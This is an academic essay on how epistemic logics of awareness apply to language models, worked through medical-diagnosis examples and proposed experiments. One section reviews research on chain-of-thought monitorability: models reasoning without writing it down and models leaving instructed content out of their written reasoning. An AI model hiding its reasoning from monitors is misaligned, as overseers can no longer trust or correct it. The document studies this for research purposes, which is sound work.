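Nobody can run this test the same way on one person, because a doctor who has heard "carbon monoxide" cannot unhear it. Psychologists can compare a group that hears the name with a group that doesn't, but not the same person in the same state with and without it. Schipper, whose decision theory gives an agent a separate set of preferences for each level of awareness, calls comparisons between them "admittedly counterfactual". A researcher can make these comparisons with a language model, because the model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, and restoring the text restores the state. Sampling still adds chance differences, so each branch needs many runs. The researcher also has to turn off any feature that carries information between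 conversations.

The branch that adds nothing must not include the possibility in another form, because a detailed option can itself raise awareness, as it does for Schipper's agents who read the fine print. If the doctor asks which of five blood tests to order and one is for carbon monoxide, every branch already contains the possibility. The question therefore has to be open, such as "What should the family do next?"

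### When a mention is also a hint

Naming a possibility can also be evidence for it. Suppose a fully aware model assigns a 10% probability to carbon monoxide being the cause, or odds of 1 to 9. If doctors are three times as likely to ask about carbon monoxide when it is the cause as when it isn't, a doctor's question about it raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. That could be enough to make the model recommend a test, even though the diagnosis had already come up in its reasoning.

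An example of Schipper's shows how easily the two effects get mixed. Someone prefers onions to all other food, but might rank them lower after learning that a certain scientist suspects onions of causing a fatal disease. The person would then have both a new possibility to consider and a reason to believe it, and either could explain the lower ranking.

The malaria branch measures how much the model follows suggestions in general, but a model may follow a plausible suggestion more readily than an implausible one. The experiment is therefore worth repeating with a family whose symptoms do not fit carbon monoxide, for example because they get headaches only at the office. A model that weighs the evidence should recommend a carbon monoxide test much less often for this family, even when the prompt names carbon monoxide. The prompt in every branch could also state that a program drew the name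 at random from a long list of illnesses. The mention would then be no evidence for the diagnosis, although the model might not treat the statement as true.

A mention can also give away too much of the answer. Zhou and Li checked whether someone could read the rest of a solution off the text they supplied. A first number and operator did not reveal the rest in any of the 150 puzzles, but long passages from the model's own successful reasoning revealed it in all 150. When such passages ended just after the first operator of the final answer, the model succeeded 99.9% of the time. Zhou and Li left these passages out of their main analysis because the success might show only that the model could follow a plan. A test for awareness of carbon monoxide should likewise mention only the name, without adding that the symptoms get worse at home.

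### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

The main objection to the third proposal is that a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is only part of its reasoning. The model in the example could have considered and rejected carbon monoxide in its hidden activations without writing about it.

This objection has become stronger as models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, that some are weakening faster than they expected. The tests included mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*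 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought. AISI's result applies to models explicitly told to leave something out and does not measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

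OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after initial training, which means they predict text better, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. So as models get better at predicting text, their own text may become a less complete record of how they reach an answer.

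When GPT-6 Astra solves a 40-minute problem and writes only the answer, it has presumably used intermediate results. A definition that counted only written reasoning would imply that the model was unaware of all of them, which would be strange. The third proposal therefore also has to cover unwritten reasoning, which makes unawareness harder to establish.

A low next-token probability doesn't show that a model considered an idea and rejected it. When the model is about to add an item to its list of diagnoses, it gives the first token of "carbon monoxide" some probability. A low value could come from an unwritten judgement that the symptoms don't fit, or from a habit left by training. In Countdown, for example, the later PPO model gave many openings a very low probability even though it could often finish them, so the low probability was not a reliable sign of whether they would work.

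The activations are a better place to look. A researcher could train a probe on descriptions of carbon monoxide poisoning and run it while the model reads about the family and writes its list. If the pattern the probe learned to detect appears, and suppressing it changes the model's advice, the possibility came up even though the model didn't write it. The pattern has to appear before anyone names the diagnosis, whereas the probe in the *Inside-Out* experiments picked out answers that the researchers had supplied.

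The mention test gives some evidence even without access to the activations. If the model had silently considered carbon monoxide and rejected it for a good reason, merely mentioning it should not change the model's advice much. A large change suggests either that the idea had not come up or that the model took the mention as a hint. The hint explanation is less likely if the controls rule out a general tendency to follow suggestions.

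### Written possibilities that change nothing

A possibility can also appear in the written reasoning without affecting the answer. A model might end every list of headache causes with carbon monoxide, because many medical texts do, and then recommend rest and fluids without taking it into account. The model would have mentioned carbon monoxide without considering it in any useful sense.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two questions that a reader might try to answer from a model's written reasoning. The question of process is which steps the model took or which topics it was thinking about, and the question of influence is why it gave the answer it did. A line about carbon monoxide may suggest that the topic came up, but it does not show whether the topic influenced the advice.

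Experiments on influence often add something to the prompt and check whether the written reasoning reveals its effect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses several such tests, including exam questions with a hint about the answer and moral questions with a suggestion that favours the wrong judgement. A second model reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and tries to detect the influence. The paper compares how well 12 models could control their written reasoning with how much that reasoning revealed, and finds that the relationship varied with the task and the test. Good control alone therefore doesn't predict whether a particular influence will stay hidden.

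A mention test in reverse can show whether a written line affects the model's advice. The researcher deletes the line about carbon monoxide and everything after it, then lets the model continue many times. If the model recommends a blood test much less often without the line, the line was affecting its advice. If the advice stays the same, the line may have had no effect, or the model may have brought the idea up again, with or without writing it.

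Deleting a line from the reasoning also fails to detect possibilities that the model considered and rejected. Suppose the model writes that carbon monoxide is unlikely because the family has a working alarm, and recommends rest. It might recommend rest even without that line, in which case deleting it would change nothing. A better test is to change the fact the rejection depends on. If the prompt is edited so that the alarm's battery is dead, a model that was weighing carbon monoxide should recommend leaving the house, while one that had only copied a familiar phrase might still recommend rest.

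## Which sense of awareness each candidate matches

A model may have a detailed internal representation of a disease and still leave it out of nearly every diagnosis it writes. It would then be aware of the disease under one proposal and unaware of it under the other two. To decide which proposal should count as awareness, we can check each against the conditions from epistemic logic, using the same two sentences, "the patient has porphyria" and "the patient does not have porphyria". Porphyria is a group of rare diseases that can cause attacks of severe stomach pain and confusion.

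| Condition | Reachable by sampling | Internally represented | Raised in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Fails if only assertions count; holds if any mention counts | Holds if one concept serves both sentences | Holds if raising the question counts, whatever the answer |
| Generated by primitive propositions | Fails, because two common ideas may rarely appear together | Comes closest, because the parts usually supply what the whole needs | Fails, because a run can raise two ideas and never join them |
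| Never knowing which thing one is unaware of | Holds for a fixed prompt but can fail across prompts | Holds, unless knowing a bare name counts as knowing what is missing | Holds at any point in a run |
| Yes or no, without degrees | Fails without a chosen cut-off | Mostly fails, because a representation can be partial | Holds for the text of one run; less clear for activations |
| Closest sense | Deriving within a budget, at best | Being able to entertain | Attending and having considered |

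### A sentence and its denial

Symmetry requires an agent to be aware of both a sentence and its negation, or of neither. Suppose a model answers a question about one patient's stomach pain 10,000 times. It asserts that she has porphyria in 200 answers and never asserts that she doesn't, because writers rarely list the rare diseases a patient lacks. If the model is aware of the sentences it can reach, and a sentence counts as reachable when the model asserts it at least once in a thousand answers, then the model is aware that she might have porphyria but unaware that she might not, which violates symmetry.

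The problem goes away if we count every answer that mentions porphyria, whether the answer accepts or rejects it. But symmetry then holds only because the definition treats the two sentences as one.

Representation could satisfy symmetry for a better reason. Elliott points out that a map that can show Sydney on the coast can also show it inland, without a special symbol for "not". A model might likewise use one pattern for porphyria in both sentences and mark the denial separately. A researcher could test this by altering the pattern and seeing whether the model's handling of both sentences changes. If the model had learned "has porphyria" only as a fixed phrase, it might not use the pattern for the denial, and symmetry would fail.

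A model's reasoning might include the line "Porphyria is unlikely, because her urine is a normal colour." The line is only a denial, but it brings up the question of whether she has the disease. Reasoning therefore satisfies symmetry if we count the questions that come up in it instead of its conclusions.

### Two ideas that never meet

Barbiturates, a class of sedatives, can trigger an attack of porphyria, so a doctor would want to consider the combination "the patient has porphyria and has taken a barbiturate". If awareness is generated by primitive propositions, anyone aware of both parts is aware of the combination.

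Reachability fails this condition. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention porphyria and 10% mention barbiturates, independently, so 1% mention both. In 30 samples, the chance of seeing any one of these ideas at least once is about 96%, but the chance of seeing both in the same answer is only 26%. At a threshold of 95%, each part is reachable but the combination isn't. The converse holds, because every answer that mentions the combination also mentions its parts.

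A model's reasoning can fail in the same way. In a single run, porphyria can come up in one paragraph and the patient's sleeping pills in another, with nothing connecting them.

Representation is a better match, because a model that has both concepts and a general way of combining ideas has what it needs to represent the combination, even if it never does. The match is not exact, because a model might have learned "porphyria cutanea tarda", the name of one type of porphyria, as a unit, without any pattern for porphyria in general. Huang and Kwast, in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*, credit John-Jules Meyer with the similar point that people sometimes perceive a whole but not its components.

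Whether awareness of a whole should bring awareness of its parts also depends on what counts as the same proposition. "She has porphyria and she doesn't" and "She has gout and she doesn't" are both true in no possible world, so they are the same proposition if a proposition is just the set of worlds in which it is true. Anyone aware of porphyria would then be aware of the contradiction about gout. If awareness of a whole also required awareness of its parts, that person would be aware of gout and, by the same reasoning, of everything else. Elliott, who works with sets of worlds, therefore doesn't require awareness of the parts. A model's activations can differ between the two contradictions, so the problem need not arise for internal representations.

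### Knowing what is missing

Under the usual conditions, an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific proposition. Reachability can break this rule because it depends on the prompt. A model that almost never mentions porphyria when asked about stomach pain might correctly name it when asked which diseases it tends to overlook in such patients. It would then know that porphyria is out of reach for the original question.

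The rule holds when the prompt is fixed. An answer that includes "I would not have thought of porphyria" mentions porphyria, and enough such answers would bring it within reach. The rule also holds for a run of reasoning, because stating that porphyria hasn't come up brings it up.

A model with no representation of porphyria could truthfully say that it doesn't know what "porphyria" means. In the revised logic of Halpern and Rêgo, an agent can have a name for something it is unaware of without understanding what the name refers to. Such names are only labels, so swapping two of them doesn't change what the agent knows. A researcher could test a language model for this by replacing "porphyria" with an invented word throughout a prompt. If the answers stayed the same apart from the word, the model was probably using "porphyria" as a label.

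An agent can still suspect that it has missed something. *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2009) argues that past experience and other people's limited awareness can support the belief that there are propositions one is unaware of. A model trained on accounts of missed diagnoses has similar grounds for warning that its list of diagnoses may be incomplete, though a doctor couldn't tell from the warning which test to order.

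### Degrees and thresholds

Schipper regards awareness as a yes-or-no matter, and in the logic a formula is either in an agent's awareness set or not. Elliott thinks all four senses of awareness come in degrees.

Reachability is the hardest to match to a yes-or-no notion of awareness, because it is a rate and someone has to choose a cut-off. Representation can also be partial. A model might represent porphyria as a disease of the blood without distinguishing it from anaemia.

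Of the candidates, the text of a single run comes closest to yes-or-no awareness, because it either mentions porphyria or doesn't. If porphyria comes up in 30% of runs, it doesn't follow that the model is 30% aware of it. Awareness sets can differ between states, so we can treat each run as a state and say that the model is aware of porphyria in some and unaware of it in others.

### Representation and being able to entertain a thought

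Representation matches awareness in the sense of being able to entertain a thought, because that ability depends on having the resources to form the thought, and no other candidate concerns resources. Representation also does best on generation by primitive propositions, one of the conditions that Elliott says fit this sense better than the others.

The main argument against this match is that a model with no pattern for porphyria might still be able to build one from a description, as with the helicopter. Failing to find the pattern would then not show that the model is unaware of porphyria. The match works only if a model also counts as representing whatever it can build from the patterns it has, which is harder to test.

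This sense of awareness is also easy to meet. A large model that overlooks porphyria in a particular patient can probably define the disease, so it could have entertained the diagnosis. If so, a lack of awareness in this sense doesn't explain the mistake.

### Reasoning, attending and having considered

The two senses of awareness that match reasoning are having considered something and attending to it, and they can differ in a long run. If a model dismisses porphyria early on and then writes thousands of words about appendicitis, it has considered porphyria for the rest of the run, but it attends to the disease only while its current computation uses the idea. The attention mechanism in transformers doesn't directly measure whether a model is attending to something in this sense, since a model can draw on an earlier word just to copy its spelling.

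Neither sense supports the usual restrictions on awareness, so the natural formal model is the unrestricted awareness set that Fagin and Halpern started with. The set for a run would contain every possibility that came up in it, but would contain the combination of porphyria and barbiturates only if the language model connected the two during that run.

Huang and Kwast, following a suggestion by Kurt Konolige, describe two ways in which such a set could work. If it is a *filter*, the agent works out all the consequences of its beliefs and then discards those outside the set. If it is a *derivator*, the agent never pursues a line of reasoning that requires a sentence outside the set. Either could explain why a model's written answer omits porphyria. With a filter, the model has already assessed the disease in its activations, so naming it should bring out that judgement. With a derivator,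 the model still has to assess the disease after it is named. A researcher could look for the difference by measuring how much the model's answer improves when it has room to reason after the disease is mentioned.

The best objection to matching reasoning with unrestricted awareness sets is that such sets can match almost anything. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review a theorem that for any finite list of formulas, even a contradictory one, there is an awareness structure whose agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. The proof uses an agent that considers no state possible. Every formula is then true in all the states it considers possible, because there are none, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. If the agent has to consider at least one state possible, its knowledge can't be contradictory, but the awareness set can still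 contain any formulas.

The logic can therefore describe every run, including one in which the model lists porphyria out of habit and ignores it. Evidence that a model really considered the disease has to come from experiments that test what the idea changes, such as the mention test.

### Reachability and algorithmic knowledge

Of the four senses of awareness in Fagin and Halpern's work, the closest match for reachability is deriving something within a given time, because a limit on the number of samples is similar to a limit on time.

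A later theory makes the computation explicit. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, divide an agent's state into an algorithm $A$ and the data $d$ that it works on. Given a formula $\varphi$ and the data, the algorithm returns one of three answers:

- "Yes" means that the agent knows $\varphi$.
- "No" means that the agent does not know $\varphi$, which is different from $\varphi$ being false.
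- "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows $\varphi$.

The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$ if $A(\varphi, d)$ is "Yes", and is aware of $\varphi$ if the answer is "Yes" or "No". An algorithm is *sound* if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. With a sound algorithm, an agent that implicitly knows $\varphi$ and is aware of it must get "Yes", because "No" would be incorrect. Algorithmic knowledge is then the same as implicit knowledge plus awareness, which is Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge.

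Suppose a program prompts a language model with the patient's notes and the question of whether she has porphyria, then samples up to 100 answers. A reliable checker examines the argument in each one. The program returns "Yes" if the checker accepts an argument that she has the disease, "No" if it accepts an argument that the notes don't settle the matter, and "?" if it accepts neither. A higher limit on samples should give fewer question marks, which Halpern and colleagues associate with greater expertise.

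Algorithmic awareness differs from reachability because someone has to give the algorithm the formula. A model that answered the question about porphyria correctly whenever asked, but never brought up the disease otherwise, would be aware of porphyria in the algorithmic sense, although the idea would be out of reach. If another model added porphyria to every list of diagnoses but could never assess it, the idea would be within reach, but the algorithm would always return "?". A system could get the first model to consider porphyria by asking it about every disease in a catalogue, but the catalogue would then supply the idea.

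An even stronger reason to doubt the match is that sampling an answer is not the same as deriving it. Halpern and colleagues imagine two trivial algorithms, one that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No". One of them must be right about whether the agent knows a given fact, and the agent can run both, but it doesn't "have" an algorithm for the question unless it knows which one to use. Similarly, a model that answers half the time that the patient has porphyria and half the time that she doesn't will soon produce the true answer but has no way to pick it out. So at best, reachability matches derivation only when there is a checker or some other way to choose among the samples.

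The algorithmic sense makes reachability's failures on the formal conditions less surprising. An algorithm's answer may depend on a formula's wording, so it can return "Yes" for one sentence and "?" for another with the same meaning. Halpern and Rêgo also doubt that generation by primitive propositions suits a computational notion of awareness.

### Knowledge that a model stores but does not voice

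Implicit knowledge is hard to make sense of in people, as Schipper's example of Newton and relativity shows. Schipper allows that the difficulty may be much smaller when awareness isn't generated by primitive propositions, because the implicit knowledge could then be partly present in the mind. Awareness based on a model's reasoning isn't generated by primitive propositions, so a fact that the model stores but doesn't raise may be a clearer case of implicit knowledge than Newton's.

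Implicit knowledge can also be measured, as the probes in the *Inside-Out* study showed. We could say that a model implicitly knows that barbiturates can trigger a porphyria attack if its weights store this fact in a usable form, even if the fact doesn't come up in a particular run.

In one of Kubono and Tojo's examples, a woman reading a cookbook implicitly knows the colour of her phone. In another, a person who has just met a cousin they had never heard of did not implicitly know about the cousin beforehand, because they had no information about the cousin. A model whose training text contained nothing about barbiturates and porphyria, directly or indirectly, would be like the second person.

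Stored knowledge is narrower than implicit knowledge as the logic defines it. Suppose a model stores the facts that barbiturates can trigger attacks and that phenobarbital is a barbiturate. By the logic's definition, the model implicitly knows that phenobarbital can trigger attacks, although that conclusion may not be stored in its weights.

Schipper's objection that becoming aware may change an agent's state of mind has less force for a model's weights. In ordinary use, naming porphyria doesn't change the weights, so they still hold whatever they stored about the disease. But naming it does change the activations, so the objection still applies to information that exists only during a run.

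Whether a model has stored the relevant information or never received it also affects how we should judge its mistakes. Elliott argues that a person who fails to act on a consequence of their beliefs is open to some criticism only if they have the concepts to represent that consequence. Similarly, a model that stores everything relevant about porphyria and still recommends a barbiturate has reasoned badly, but if its training text left out the disease, the fault lies in what its developers gave it.

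The stored facts can count as explicit rather than implicit beliefs in the logic of Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*. An agent in this logic has a *belief base*, a list of the formulas it has stored. It explicitly believes whatever is in the base, implicitly believes whatever follows from the base, and is aware of a basic proposition if that proposition appears anywhere in the base. If a model's belief base is everything its weights store, a fact about porphyria that it has stored but not stated is an explicit belief, and the model is aware of the disease. If the base is only the text in front of the model, the model is unaware of porphyria until the word appears in that text.

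### Which system is unaware

The choice between those two belief bases depends partly on what we count as the agent. Halpern and colleagues say that we can divide a system in more than one way, and that the best division depends on the application. A decryption key, for example, can count as part of an agent's data or as part of its algorithm. With a language model, the agent could be the trained weights, the weights together with a context, a single run, or a character that the model plays.

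Suppose the model can explain porphyria well but raises it in only 30% of its answers about this patient. If the agent is the weights, it is aware of porphyria, because the weights contain what the model needs to consider the diagnosis. No prompt can change that, though further training could. The weights don't attend to anything while nobody is running them, so the senses that match reasoning don't apply. Their behaviour can also differ greatly between prompts. In Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning, one agent can hold several separate sets of beliefs that conflict with one another, as if it were made up of many minds. The weights could be like this, with different prompts bringing out different sets.

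If the agent is the weights with the patient's notes as context, its awareness in the reachability sense depends on the threshold and on how many samples the user draws. Adding the word "porphyria" to the notes creates a different agent, because the notes are part of the agent.

If the agent is a single run, it is unaware of porphyria in seven cases out of ten. Two runs from the same notes can differ in their awareness, like two doctors with the same education who see the same patient. A run can also become aware of porphyria halfway through, when the idea comes up.

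The character is the hardest case. Suppose a user asks the model to write as a doctor in 1800, before anyone had described porphyria. The character is unaware of the disease, although the model's weights encode it. The model's hidden activations may even represent the disease while the model avoids mentioning it. *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, 2023) offers a way to describe this, because its logic represents what one agent is aware of from another agent's viewpoint. In the paper's example, a shop owner has discovered a cheaper source of supplies and is unaware that a rival has not thought of it. The owner may therefore misjudge what the rival can work out. A model makes a similar mistake if it has the doctor diagnose porphyria.

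In that logic, an agent that is unaware of a proposition can't attribute awareness of it to anyone else. A model with no representation of porphyria could therefore write that a specialist recognised the patient's rare disease, but could not attribute to the specialist the thought that it was porphyria.

The choice of agent also affects the rule about knowing what one is unaware of. The model can know that its character has never thought of porphyria without breaking the rule, just as the owner of the firm knows that the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. But if the character is the agent and says "I am unaware that this patient might have porphyria", it breaks the rule.

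### If a model has no beliefs

On another view, a language model has no beliefs or knowledge, only text and the computation that produces it. The conditions on awareness would then describe it only from the outside.

Logicians have long used knowledge in an external sense. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defines it for the components of any machine. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the whole system in which the component is in its current state. For example, if a thermostat's switch is closed only when the room is below 18 degrees, the thermostat knows that the room is cold whenever the switch is closed. The designer uses this kind of knowledge to reason about the machine, which can't use it to answer questions and doesn't need to believe anything.

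This external notion satisfies negative introspection, so by Modica and Rustichini's definition every component is aware of everything. Even the thermostat would be aware that the patient might have porphyria. An observer can avoid this result by adding an awareness set, but then the observer decides what goes into it.

On this view, symmetry and the other conditions are rules for how an observer describes the model. We can still test the three candidates by experiment, because they concern the model's text and activations. For example, we can check whether naming porphyria changes the model's advice, whatever we say about its beliefs.

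External knowledge is not enough for every purpose. Halpern and colleagues introduced algorithmic knowledge because an agent must be able to compute what it knows in order to act on it. If a model recommends a urine test because porphyria came up in its reasoning, the recommendation depends on something the model computed. That run differs from one in which the disease never came up, even if neither involves a belief.
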